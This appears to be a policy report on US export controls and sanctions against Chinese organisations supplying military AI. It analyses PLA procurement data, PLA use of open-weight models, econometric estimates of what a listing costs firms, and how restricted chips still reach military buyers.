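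Of the 338 organisations, 243 were nontraditional vendors, 55 were research institutions and 40 were state-owned companies. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010, and most were small. But eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of radars and military electronics, won 90 contracts, the most of any company. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won at least 20.

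iFlytek Digital also shows how much the word "nontraditional" depends on what a company chooses to disclose. It used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2019 for its part in state surveillance. In 2021, iFlytek reportedly sold its shares, but the people who ultimately benefited from the new ownership were iFlytek executives. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker in the same category, has taken large investments from two regional governments. McFaul and colleagues say plainly that many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or concealed ties to the state. The count of 243 is good evidence that the PLA buys from companies outside the old arms industry, but poor evidence that those companies are independent.

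The study has other limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. It contains no classified contracts, some notices from early 2023 are missing, and about a quarter of the 2,857 notices list no price. Those with prices total $535.5 million over two years, while the PLA spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The researchers don't claim that their sample is representative. An award also doesn't prove that anyone delivered a working system. In February 2026, Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with some of the largest PLA contracts for AI tools, lost the right to bid for a year because it had submitted falsified documents, according to QOSHE.

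### How many suppliers were on a list

In their earlier study, Fedasiuk and colleagues identified 273 suppliers behind 343 AI-related contracts from 2020. Only 22 of them (8 per cent) faced specific restrictions under the lists of the Commerce, Treasury and Defense departments. This figure covers all three departments, so the Entity List's own share can't have been higher, though some commentators quote the figure for that list alone.

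That figure is out of date. It is based on contracts from 2020 and the lists of 2021, and the United States has since listed Zhipu, BAAI, several Inspur subsidiaries and many others. Counting the new names would not be enough to update it, because the suppliers have changed too. McFaul and colleagues report that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their newer dataset were not subject to American sanctions. This finding is broadly consistent with the old figure, but less precise.

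### How far a short list reaches

Suppose the United States wanted to list the winners in the 2025 dataset, starting with those that won the most contracts. The first two rows below use shares that McFaul and colleagues report, and the rest is calculated from their counts.

| Organisations listed | Share of the 2,857 contracts | Contracts reached by each additional name |
|---|---|---|
| The top 25 | 23% | About 26 |
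| All 174 that won three or more | 45% | About 4 |
| All 338 that won two or more | About 56% | 2 |
| All 1,560 | 100% | About 1 |

The returns from adding names fall quickly. The first 25 cover almost a quarter of the contracts, but covering nearly another quarter takes 149 more. After that, officials would have to investigate a company, collect "specific and articulable facts" and vote, all to reach one or two small contracts.

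A list of the 40 state-owned companies would cover 63 per cent of the $387.1 million that the study attributes to its three categories, but only 27 per cent of the priced contracts. State-owned companies won $242.9 million, nontraditional vendors $100.8 million and research institutions $43.4 million. The average contract was worth about $747,000 for a state-owned company and $170,000 for a nontraditional vendor. Dividing totals by averages gives roughly 325 priced contracts for state-owned companies out of nearly 1,190.

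The 63 per cent figure somewhat overstates the state-owned share, because it leaves out most of the companies that won only one contract. If none of those companies was state-owned, the state-owned share of all the priced contracts would be about 45 per cent, which is still a lot for 40 organisations.

Which measure is better depends on what the government wants to slow down. To hold back large projects, it should measure contract value and list the state-owned companies. If it is more worried about cheap software spreading quickly through ordinary PLA units, it should count contracts, and by that measure a short list misses most of the activity. Neither measure tracks military importance well. Northwestern Polytechnical University won close to $167,000 to develop an intelligent system for shared human and machine decision-making, while a CETC institute in Nanjing won $5.1 million for a big-data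 information system. Despite its lower price, the university's project might matter more in a war, or it might produce a demonstration that nobody uses.

The 40 state-owned organisations are parent companies, and CETC alone has dozens of semi-independent research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. While the affiliates rule is suspended, officials would have to name each subsidiary separately, so covering all 40 could take several hundred entries. The Chinese Academy of Sciences presents a similar problem, with 44 affiliated organisations among the bidders.

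Listing an organisation also does not prevent the PLA from buying from it. The United States listed the CETC institute in Nanjing in December 2022, and the institute won all five of its contracts in the dataset after that.

### When an army uses a model that anyone can download

Developers of general AI models are harder to classify than contractors. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, meaning that they publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. An army can use such a model without signing a contract with the developer, paying the developer or telling the developer about the use.

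PLA units sought to use Chinese companies' AI models in 2025, though their requests don't show whether they did. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March notice in which a unit in Anhui Province wanted a training ground for cyber operations that would work with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and with other large models. In May, a PLA laboratory planned to use a DeepSeek model and Alibaba's Qwen for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, and asked for Nvidia chips to run them. In August, another unit requested a DeepSeek-based system for translation, document drafting, flight path analysis and image comparison. Another request was for DeepSeek-enabled software to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

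None of these requests shows that DeepSeek or Alibaba took part. According to the Jamestown Foundation, most of the contracts the PLA awarded for tools built on DeepSeek went to private integrators, which install a model and adapt it for a customer. One of them, 100 Trust, supplies hardware based mainly on Huawei's processors. An analyst who searched the award notices for DeepSeek's customers would find the integrators' customers instead.

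Reuse on this scale is normal for open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. American companies use some of the same Chinese model families that the PLA has asked for. Use of Qwen alone therefore does not make Alibaba, its developer, a supplier to the user.

American developers have a similar problem, even with models they don't publish. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese systems for defence work (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). This is hardly evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic supports the PLA, and it would be odd to judge DeepSeek more strictly based on similar documents.

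### Telling support from use

A procurement notice that names DeepSeek is weak evidence about DeepSeek because PLA units would probably ask for a good, free Chinese model whether or not its developer was willing to help. The reasoning can be put in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the developer is willing ÷ chance of seeing it if not).

Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent belief that a developer willingly supports the PLA. Suppose too, with invented numbers, that such notices would appear 95 per cent of the time if it did and 90 per cent of the time if it didn't. Finding a notice would raise the analyst's belief only to about 21 per cent. But suppose a record of the PLA paying the developer to adapt a model would turn up 30 per cent of the time for a willing developer and 1 per cent of the time for an unwilling one (through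 a forgery or a mistaken name, say). Finding that record would raise the belief from 20 to 88 per cent. Not finding one would lower it only to 15 per cent, because most such payments would stay hidden.

Evidence other than a payment could also connect a developer to military use of its model. Its engineers might have installed the model at a military site or trained a special version on military data. The developer might also have bid for a PLA contract or obtained clearance for secret work. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, what the developer did when it learned who the customer was also matters, because it could have closed the account. The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off a user who has already downloaded the files.

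Contacts between a developer and the military suggest that the developer supports military work, but they don't prove it. Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November 2026 that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the two, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), but they did not say what the visitors discussed. A PLA notice from October 2024 had also called for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. The visits are better evidence of support than the notice, because the PLA doesn't need to visit a developer to download its model, but they could have been sales meetings that led to nothing.

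Political ties and use by military engineers are weak evidence that a company builds military AI. DeepSeek's founder met Xi Jinping at a symposium in February 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and a senior designer of Chinese fighter jets has said that his team uses DeepSeek. A leading Chinese AI company could attract both kinds of attention even if it had no military business.

Some people think it doesn't matter whether a developer is willing to work for the military. McFaul and Bresnick argue that commercial laboratories build China's most capable models and the PLA uses them, so restricting the laboratories' access to American computing power would slow the PLA as well. This is a serious argument for restrictions, even if every developer is reluctant, but a much weaker one for naming a particular developer as a military supplier. It applies to every good Chinese laboratory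 that publishes its models, including one that turned down all military work. A government that accepts the argument would do better to control the chips and be open about doing so.

### Wrong names and missing names

Attempts to identify organisations that build military AI can miss some of them or wrongly include others. Reducing one error makes the other more likely, as is the case with universities.

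Fifty-one universities in the 2025 dataset won at least two AI-related contracts. The Australian tracker rates 29 of them high or very high risk and 14 medium or low, and has no entry for the other eight. A foreign university that refused only partners rated high or very high would therefore have avoided 57 per cent of these contract winners. East China Normal University, which the tracker rates low-risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps an unmanned vehicle interpret its surroundings. Nankai University, also rated low-risk, won three. Beijing University of Technology, which is not in the tracker, won three, including one for a prototype that lets a swarm of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

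The tracker's ratings may be wrong for some universities, and the institute announced an update in August 2025. But a rating describes a whole university, and a contract may involve only one professor and a few students. Putting all of East China Normal University on the Entity List because of five contracts would also restrict its historians and marine biologists, who don't work on unmanned vehicles. A government could list the laboratory instead if it knew which one was involved, but award notices often name only the university.

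An exporter searching a list for one spelling of a company's name may miss another. Sichuan Tengden, for example, uses that spelling in English, although a more literal rendering of its Chinese name would be Tengdun. Silverado, an American policy group, argues that identifying the exact legal entity limits economic harm and gives the government a stronger case against anyone who deals with it anyway. Even an exact name can become useless if the company is small, because, as QOSHE notes, the person who controls it can dissolve it and register the same team under a new name.

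Critics of the American lists say they make both kinds of error. The CSET counts support those who think the lists miss too much. QOSHE calls the Entity List's neglect of obscure private companies a structural blind spot. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), lawmakers also urged the Pentagon to extend the 1260H list, not only to firms that make large AI models but also to makers of batteries, displays and consumer smart devices.

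That letter is close to what the other critics fear. The Wire China's *Getting Strict on Chinese Military Companies* (2026) called some of the Pentagon's June 2026 additions surprising. Silverado compares the growth of American lists and end-user controls to "death from a thousand cuts". The court cases partly support this complaint, since judges found the Pentagon's evidence against Xiaomi and WuXi AppTec inadequate.

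The two complaints are compatible because they concern different organisations. A list can include Alibaba, on evidence mostly about its government connections, and omit a drone-software company with three PLA contracts. Famous companies attract attention from Congress, but finding unknown ones requires reading procurement notices in Chinese. Giving more weight to contracts and less to official titles and affiliations would be a better remedy for both errors. The choice of names would then reflect military work, though this wouldn't justify listing all 1,560 contract winners, since most won a single contract, often for a modest sum.

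### Who can be identified with confidence

Analysts can be most certain about the state-owned arms companies, their research institutes and the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of seven public universities that work closely with the PLA. All seven won AI-related contracts in the 2025 dataset, 114 in total, and their military role was already well known. Private companies that sell finished military equipment can be nearly as easy to identify. Sichuan Tengden's TB-001 combat drone has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan for the PLA Rocket Force, so there is little doubt that the company supplies the military.

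An analyst can be confident that a civilian university has a contract, but much less confident about who inside the university is doing the work. Analysts can identify small integrators on the day they win an award, though the information may go out of date within a year or two. The public record shows that the PLA wants to use the general models DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM. It doesn't show that the developers DeepSeek or Alibaba agreed to help, and the evidence about Zhipu, which develops GLM, is suggestive at best.

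The commercial developers with the most to lose from being put on a sanctions list are also the ones whose refusal of military work would be hardest to confirm from public evidence, which is a problem for deterrence.

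## What a listing costs the organisation

Listing the right organisation achieves little if the listing barely affects it. Economists have studied this effect mainly through company accounts, and the latest estimate is that Chinese companies shrink a great deal after being put on the Entity List. The effect on their research is less clear, and these studies did not measure the effect on the PLA.

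### Comparing companies with and without a listing

Researchers usually estimate what a listing costs a company with a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change at the listed company and subtracts the change at similar companies that no government listed. The subtraction is needed because the listed company would have changed anyway. Suppose its annual revenue grows from 100 million to 110 million yuan over three years, while revenue at each of the similar companies grows from 100 million to 150 million. The estimated effect of the listing is 10 − 50, or minus 40 million yuan, even though the listed company's revenue grew.

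The method assumes that the listed company would otherwise have grown at the same pace as the companies it is compared with, which is doubtful for AI developers. Officials often list a company because it is advancing, and such a company might have grown faster than its peers, in which case the comparison understates the damage. If officials instead pick companies that foreign customers were already avoiding, the comparison overstates it. Researchers can check whether the two groups grew at similar rates before the listing, which would support the assumption but not prove it.

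A listing can also affect unlisted companies. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn 2022), a presentation of research on sanctioned Russian companies, describes two ways this can distort a comparison between listed and unlisted companies. If customers move from a listed company to its unlisted rivals, the rivals grow and the gap between them overstates the listed company's loss. If foreign suppliers stop serving the whole industry, listed and unlisted companies both shrink and the gap understates the loss.

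Governments also make a listed company's accounts harder to interpret. A state can compensate the company with contracts or cheap loans, so it looks healthy while taxpayers bear the cost. Armies keep the performance of their weapons secret, so economists can't tell whether a supplier's targeting software got worse, even if they can count its employees.

### Chinese companies on the Entity List

The most recent estimate comes from *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* by Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), who all work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They used accounts for 2012 to 2024 from Orbis, a commercial database of company finances. Of the 1,227 Chinese names on the list, 660 matched a company with some financial data, and 149 had enough years of accounts to study. The pool of unlisted companies in the same industries had 115,333 members.

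The Commerce Department listed these companies in different years, so the researchers estimated the effect separately for each year's group. For companies listed in year *g*, the effect by year *t* is, in simplified form:

effect = (average change among those companies from year *g* − 1 to year *t*) − (weighted average change among companies still unlisted in year *t*).

The weights are larger for unlisted companies that resembled the listed ones before the listing. As a check, the researchers also repeatedly matched each listed company with a similar company chosen at random from its industry, and the overall results were in the same direction.

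On average, listed companies had 58 per cent less revenue, 36 per cent fewer assets and 33 per cent fewer employees than the comparison predicted. The revenue gap grew from 35 per cent after one year to 82 per cent after five, though the five-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020, when the list included far fewer Chinese entries.

Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect on profit or solvency (the ability to cover debts). They conclude that a listing usually makes a company smaller without forcing it out of business. They acknowledge that their sample could hardly have shown companies going out of business, because it includes only those still reporting accounts at least three years after their listing.

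The fall in sales is surprising because a listing restricts what a company buys. The researchers suggest that worse components might make worse products, that customers might treat the listing as a warning, or that the company might be unable to make enough to fill its orders. They can't separate these explanations with their data, but the difference matters for military AI because a company that lost customers over its reputation may still have the same engineers and chips as before.

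The lost revenue may also have moved to another company. If the owners of a listed company transfer its contracts to a new, unlisted one, the old company's accounts will show a collapse in revenue while the work continues. Albertson and colleagues could not systematically observe such transfers. Evasion can therefore reduce the damage a listing does while making that damage look larger in the accounts.

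It would also be a mistake to apply the 58 per cent to an AI laboratory. The estimate requires three years of accounts after a listing, which excludes any organisation listed in 2023 or later, including Zhipu. BAAI is a non-profit, and many other listed organisations aren't companies either. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) counted 732 separate Chinese organisations on three Commerce Department lists, 235 of them universities and institutions. The average company in the MITRE sample had about 640 employees and 700 million yuan in annual revenue before its listing, so the estimate describes mid-sized suppliers better than large companies like Huawei.

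In the sample, electronics and computer companies lost revenue faster than the others, which fits their reliance on American parts. But their assets did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that the Chinese state may be supporting some of them.

The Pentagon's 1260H list seems to cost companies much less, at least at first. On 9 June 2026, after news of the latest additions, Alibaba's shares fell 1.43 per cent and WuXi AppTec's fell 3.7 per cent, while Baidu's and BYD's rose slightly, according to prices in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). The whole Hong Kong market was weak that day, so even the falls may have had little to do with the list. Lawyers told Liu that the companies worried mainly about their reputations and possible harsher restrictions later.

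### When the state pays instead

Ahn and Ludema (2017) studied the American and European sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. They matched the sanctions lists to nearly 600 companies and over 2,000 subsidiaries, and compared them with unsanctioned companies in the same country and sector. This comparison helps separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the collapse in the oil price at about the same time. The sanctioned companies lost about a quarter of their revenue, over half of their asset value and about a third of their employees relative to the others.

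The sanctions legally covered only subsidiaries in which a sanctioned company held a majority stake, but minority-owned subsidiaries suffered similar losses. Foreign partners apparently avoided both. This suggests that a company just under 50 per cent owned by a sanctioned one may be less safe than the rule implies. But many of the sanctions on Russia were harsher than an Entity List entry, because they banned all dealings with the target.

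Ahn and Ludema also built a model of the losses. A sanction takes away some of a company's inputs. If *n* is the fraction that it can still buy and *ξ* measures how easily one input replaces another, the cost of making one unit rises from 1 to

*c* = *n*^(1/(1 − *ξ*)).

The company's revenue from private customers is then proportional to *c*^(1 − *σ*), where *σ* measures how strongly customers react to the price. In an invented example where the company loses a fifth of its inputs (*n* = 0.8), *ξ* is 3 and *σ* is 4, its costs rise by 12 per cent and this revenue falls by 28 per cent. If the inputs are much easier to replace, with *ξ* at 11, costs rise by only 2 per cent and revenue falls by about 6 per cent. The damage therefore depends heavily on whether the missing inputs have good substitutes. Ahn found much larger losses in sectors that relied on Western services such as finance and technology.

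In the model, the government is a customer of the company. If it needs the company's products badly enough, it can credibly threaten to nationalise the company, which lets it take all the profits. But the government then also absorbs the losses from the sanction, because it would rather pay more than go without the product.

Ahn and Ludema tested this with official Russian lists of companies the government considered important to defence, employment or the banking system. Ahn's version of the data includes 374 of these strategic companies, 40 of which were under sanctions. Their advantage over other sanctioned companies offset all of the estimated loss of revenue and about half of the losses in assets and staff. Forty companies are too few for a precise figure, but the pattern is what one would expect. Ahn's examples of protected companies include Almaz-Antey, which makes air-defence missiles.

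Ahn estimates companies' losses at roughly $95 billion and the cost of protecting the strategic ones at another $77 billion. He calls the extrapolation behind the first figure naive, and he was presenting as an economist from the State Department, which helps to design sanctions. He borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's argument that a bullet stopped by a bulletproof vest was still worth buying if the vest cost the enemy a lot. By the same reasoning, sanctions can be worthwhile even when their targets are protected, if that protection is expensive.

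For much military AI, offsetting the effect of sanctions on a supplier seems cheap. The PLA's contracts with private AI suppliers are so small on average that it could easily pay double the price to keep a supplier going. Restrictions on advanced chips are more expensive to offset, because the Chinese state has to pay for whole factories to replace what it can't import.

Some studies have found that the Russian companies lost little. Gaur, Settles and Väätänen compared 180 sanctioned companies and hundreds of their subsidiaries with more than 36,000 other companies from 2011 to 2020 and found no lasting damage to revenue or employment, according to the University of Florida (2023). Nigmatulina (2025), whose work Albertson and colleagues review, found that sanctioned companies imported less but ended up with more revenue and capital.

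These results can be partly reconciled. Ahn's data stop in 2016, so companies may have suffered early and recovered later. State contracts and loans to sanctioned companies could also have left less credit for everyone else, making the sanctioned companies look better by comparison. Either way, the Russian evidence suggests that China's listed companies may not keep shrinking, especially those the PLA needs.

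### Research spending and patents

A listed company might respond by investing in its own technology. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, compared manufacturers traded on the Chinese stock market before and after their listing. They found that research intensity rose by 16.58 per cent in the following year, partly because of government subsidies, and that the rise was larger in state-owned companies.

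Research intensity is normally research spending divided by sales, so it can rise while research spending falls. If a company's sales fall by half and it cuts its research budget by 40 per cent, its research intensity rises by 20 per cent (0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2). The revenue losses that Albertson and colleagues report make this a real possibility.

Studies disagree on whether a listing increases a company's research and innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) used data on companies traded in mainland China from 2017 to 2022 and found that research input and patent applications rose after a listing, mainly in companies that faced strong competition and high production costs. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also found that listings stimulated innovation. But *Technology Sanction and Firm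 R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matched listed companies with similar ones over 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending or research intensity.

Research using international patent records suggests that a listing does harm companies. Listed companies filed fewer patents, and the quality of those patents, measured by citations, also fell. The drop in filings came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies that already had many patents lost less. If these findings are right, a listing does some of its damage by ending collaborations, which matters for AI research because so much of the knowledge passes between people.

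The evidence doesn't support a confident claim in either direction. Patent counts are also a poor measure of AI ability. A company can file more patents to please officials who award subsidies, and a patent on image compression is weak evidence of whether the company can train a better model. A fairer test would compare the models of listed and unlisted laboratories over several years, accounting for the computing power each could obtain.

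### What American suppliers lost

Every refused sale also costs the seller money. Crosignani and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers the Commerce Department put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. They had share prices for 156 of these suppliers between 2010 and 2022, covering 250 cases in which a customer was listed.

Within 20 days of the announcement, suppliers' shares had fallen about 2.5 per cent further than predicted from how each company's shares had previously moved with the market. This difference, an estimate of the announcement's effect, came to $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all of them. The total measures lost market value, based on what investors expected at the time, rather than cancelled orders.

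The suppliers' accounts show that investors were right to worry. Their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to similar companies that also sold to China. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. They did not cut investment, but banks lent them less and charged them more.

| Companies studied | Years of accounts | Revenue | Employees | Source |
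|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian companies under US or EU sanctions | 2012–2016 | Down about 25% | Down about 33% | Ahn and Ludema; Ahn |
| Chinese companies on the Entity List | 2012–2024 | Down 58% | Down 33% | Albertson and colleagues |
| American suppliers of listed Chinese companies | 2007–2022 | Down 8.6% | Down 6.6% | Crosignani and colleagues |

All these figures are measured relative to similar companies. The American percentages are the smallest, but they apply to large businesses that the United States wants to keep strong. Crosignani and colleagues stress that the losses fall on the producers of the technology the controls are meant to protect. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later paper by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that American mutual funds holding the suppliers' shares also earned lower returns.

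Much of the suppliers' loss came from unlisted customers. After one Chinese customer was listed, American suppliers also ended more relationships with other Chinese companies and formed new ones at less than half the previous rate. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared future listings, or feared that an unlisted customer would resell their goods to a listed one. They found no sign over the next three years that suppliers had replaced the lost customers at home or in allied countries.

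The listed Chinese companies adapted more easily. They found new Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Suppliers outside the United States also sold more. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, kept selling advanced equipment to listed Chinese companies for years before the Dutch government restricted those sales.

This can be consistent with a 58 per cent fall in revenue, because the number of suppliers does not measure the quality of what they supply. A company that replaces an American chip designer with a Chinese one has as many suppliers as before, but its chips may be slower. For an AI developer, that could mean training a smaller model or waiting longer for a result.

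### How often sanctions achieve their purpose

Sanctions can harm a target without achieving their purpose. The largest attempt to assess whether they achieve it is the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, which brought together more than 50 scholars and officials between 2009 and 2016 to study United Nations sanctions, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*.

The researchers divided the sanctions on each country into episodes to track changes in the measures and their aims. An early version of the database contained 56 episodes, with more than 280 pieces of information on each. The researchers then judged separately how well the sanctions in each episode had coerced, constrained and signalled. Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert (2016) note in the conclusion to their book on the project that, while they were working, the UN added eleven episodes to existing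 programmes and began five new ones.

According to Biersteker and van Bergeijk, sanctions succeeded in coercing their targets 10 per cent of the time and in constraining or signalling 27 per cent of the time. The researchers studied so few episodes that judging a handful of them differently would change the percentages noticeably, and they had no unsanctioned group to compare each target with.

The UN figures are a poor guide to the odds for an AI laboratory, because the Security Council's targets were mostly governments, armed groups and individuals, and all UN members had to apply the measures. American listings usually lack such broad support. But a company that depends on foreign chips may be easier to constrain than a rebel group that can buy rifles almost anywhere.

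The conditions under which sanctions on countries succeed apply to organisations better than the success rates do. Using another database of almost 200 cases, Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that sanctions work about a third of the time, but almost half the time when trade with the country imposing them exceeds a tenth of the target's economy. An organisation's dependence on American goods should matter in the same way. Sanctions the target expects do less harm, because it can stockpile goods and find other suppliers in advance. Chinese AI companies have had plenty of warning since the first listings in 2019.

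About 40 per cent of the successes in changing a target's behaviour came within the first year. In the MITRE estimates, by contrast, the loss of revenue kept growing for five years, so a company can go on losing business long after its managers have decided not to give in.

### From the company to the army

A listing can cause three kinds of loss. The company can lose money and staff, its AI systems can fall behind, or the army that uses them can become less capable. Researchers have carefully measured the first, though mostly for companies outside AI. They have only indirect measures of the second, such as research spending and patents. None of the studies described here measured the third.

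A listing that reduces an organisation's revenue doesn't necessarily reduce its ability or willingness to build military AI. If a listing drives away a speech-recognition company's foreign customers, the company loses revenue, but its software works as well as before. Its managers also have more reason to look for military contracts, so the army might even end up with a more willing supplier.

iFlytek shows why revenue is a poor measure of how a listing affects a company's military work. Years after the United States listed iFlytek, its former subsidiary iFlytek Digital won more of the PLA's AI contracts than any other nontraditional vendor in the Georgetown data. The listing didn't stop companies linked to iFlytek from working with the PLA. It may still have made the work more expensive or the software worse, but the contract awards don't show whether it did.

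China sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker whose aircraft use AI to steer around obstacles, in October 2024, and the company had to ration batteries. The shortage didn't make its navigation software any less capable, but it could reduce how long its drones flew. Suppose, hypothetically, that a battery lasts 30 minutes and takes 90 minutes to recharge. A crew with four batteries can keep a drone in the air almost continuously, while a crew with one can fly for only 30 minutes in every two hours, about a quarter as long.

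A sanction on an ordinary component that is hard to replace can affect military users faster than one on the AI itself, but the effect may end sooner. A battery shortage lasts until another factory can supply enough suitable batteries, while a shortage of the most advanced chips can last for years because few companies can make them.

### Weapons that are nearly finished

Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, argued that new American export controls would not stop Chinese technologies already on track for 2027. American intelligence agencies believe that Xi Jinping has told the PLA to be ready for an operation against Taiwan by that year. The developers of a nearly finished weapon have usually already bought the parts and trained the people they need.

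Kavanagh thought the controls were probably aimed at capabilities that would be ready in 2035. This view answers the complaint that a listing comes too late, and MITRE's finding that losses grow over five years gives it some support. But ten years is also long enough for Chinese suppliers to improve. Albertson and colleagues found that listed companies' intangible assets, which include patents and software, recovered somewhat in the fourth and fifth years, and they suspect new patents were the reason.

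Much military AI takes less time to develop than a warship or a missile. The PLA wants most of the AI projects it advertises finished within months, so a supplier can often complete one with the chips it already owns before a listing has much effect. If the supplier still can't get new chips a few years later, it may struggle, because its chips will be old and the next project will need a much larger model.

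## How restricted technology still reaches military buyers

A listed supplier runs short of chips only if its other options also fail. It may be able to order through an unlisted subsidiary, buy from a dealer inside China, or rent computing power abroad. It can also use a model someone else has trained, or switch to Chinese chips. A different American rule applies to each route, and some routes break no rule.

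### Inspur's subsidiaries

The Commerce Department put Inspur Group, China's largest server maker, on the Entity List on 2 March 2023. It added six of Inspur's subsidiaries on 25 March 2025. For almost 25 months, an American company needed a licence to supply the parent but could generally sell to those subsidiaries without one, if no other control applied to the goods.

In its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that Inspur subsidiaries had acquired or tried to acquire American items for Chinese government or military supercomputer projects. Tom's Hardware reported in *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* that Inspur had used some of these subsidiaries to get around its own place on the blacklist. The Bureau gave no quantities, so outsiders can't tell how much equipment got through.

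The Entity List failed here because the six were legally separate buyers. The suspended affiliates rule would close that gap for any of the six that were at least half owned by Inspur. Crowell & Moring note that the Bureau extended the suspension without considering the public comments it had received, and has not said whether it will change the rule.

For now, naming each company is laborious. The entry for Inspur Electronic Information Industry gives eight other names and 19 addresses. Three of the addresses are number 1036 on Inspur Road, Wave Road and Langchao Road in Jinan. These are probably the same place, since *langchao* means "wave" and is also Inspur's Chinese name.

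### Dealers inside China

Military buyers rarely order directly from American chip companies and instead use dealers. The classic study of these dealers is CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022), now mainly of historical interest. It searched about 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies such as Nvidia and Intel. None of the seven Chinese suppliers was on an American end-user list.

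Listing all seven dealers would have achieved little, because others could have replaced them. CSET compared this approach to "whack-a-mole". It also found that probably none of the 97 chips would have needed an export licence from any government. It proposed working with Taiwan and South Korea, where most of them are made, to control chips by their technical characteristics instead. In October 2022, the United States imposed controls of this kind, which stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 chip to all buyers in China.

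PLA units kept requesting advanced American-designed AI hardware, and McFaul and Bresnick describe hundreds of these requests between 2023 and 2026. The PLA laboratory that planned to use DeepSeek and Qwen models for infrared research in May 2025 wanted sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run them. Another request, in July, was for a server with H20s, a less powerful Nvidia chip, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". The requests don't prove that the PLA received the chips, and McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess from their documents how many American chips the PLA uses.

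In *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (June 2026), WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, reports that it analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 named a particular AI chip. It says it traced 374 companies connected with the purchases, from large publicly traded distributors to one-employee firms that existed only to bid for a single listed buyer's contracts.

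WireScreen concluded that the controls had caused "real friction" without cutting off the Chinese military. Some tenders failed, suppliers ran short, and buyers worked harder to hide what they were doing. A failed tender might make a unit wait months or settle for a weaker chip. Such delays are a success for the controls, though they would not appear in a supplier's accounts.

WireScreen sells supply-network tracing, so it has a commercial interest in showing that Chinese networks are hard to trace. Its headline also overstates its evidence. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out that the records don't show whether restricted chips reached the military. A record doesn't necessarily indicate a violation either. The A100 appears in 177 records, more than any other chip, but the study starts in 2019, and the United States banned A100 sales to China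 only in October 2022. Another 70 records name the A800, a version that Nvidia could lawfully sell in China for about a year.

Two other reviews support the general finding. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, and the New York Times reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents and found that organisations on the Entity List had bought restricted chips. Reuters later examined 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, some of which record purchases and not just requests.

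The clearest case in the Reuters review is Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. The university bought two Nvidia H200 chips from a little-known local company for 874,700 yuan in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reported that the university's cybersecurity school had bought two more in September, and that the notices of both purchases later disappeared from the university's website.

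Award notices are better evidence than requests, because Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. But the notices don't show military use. The October chips were for the university's management school, which may have wanted them for something ordinary.

Nvidia mainly argues that the quantities are trivial. A spokesman told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and that China had more than enough chips of its own for military uses. Nvidia also said, in a reply quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips. This is a good argument against the idea that the PLA is training a leading general model on smuggled hardware, but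 it is less convincing about the work the PLA advertises, since one laboratory that wanted to model infrared signals asked for only sixteen chips.

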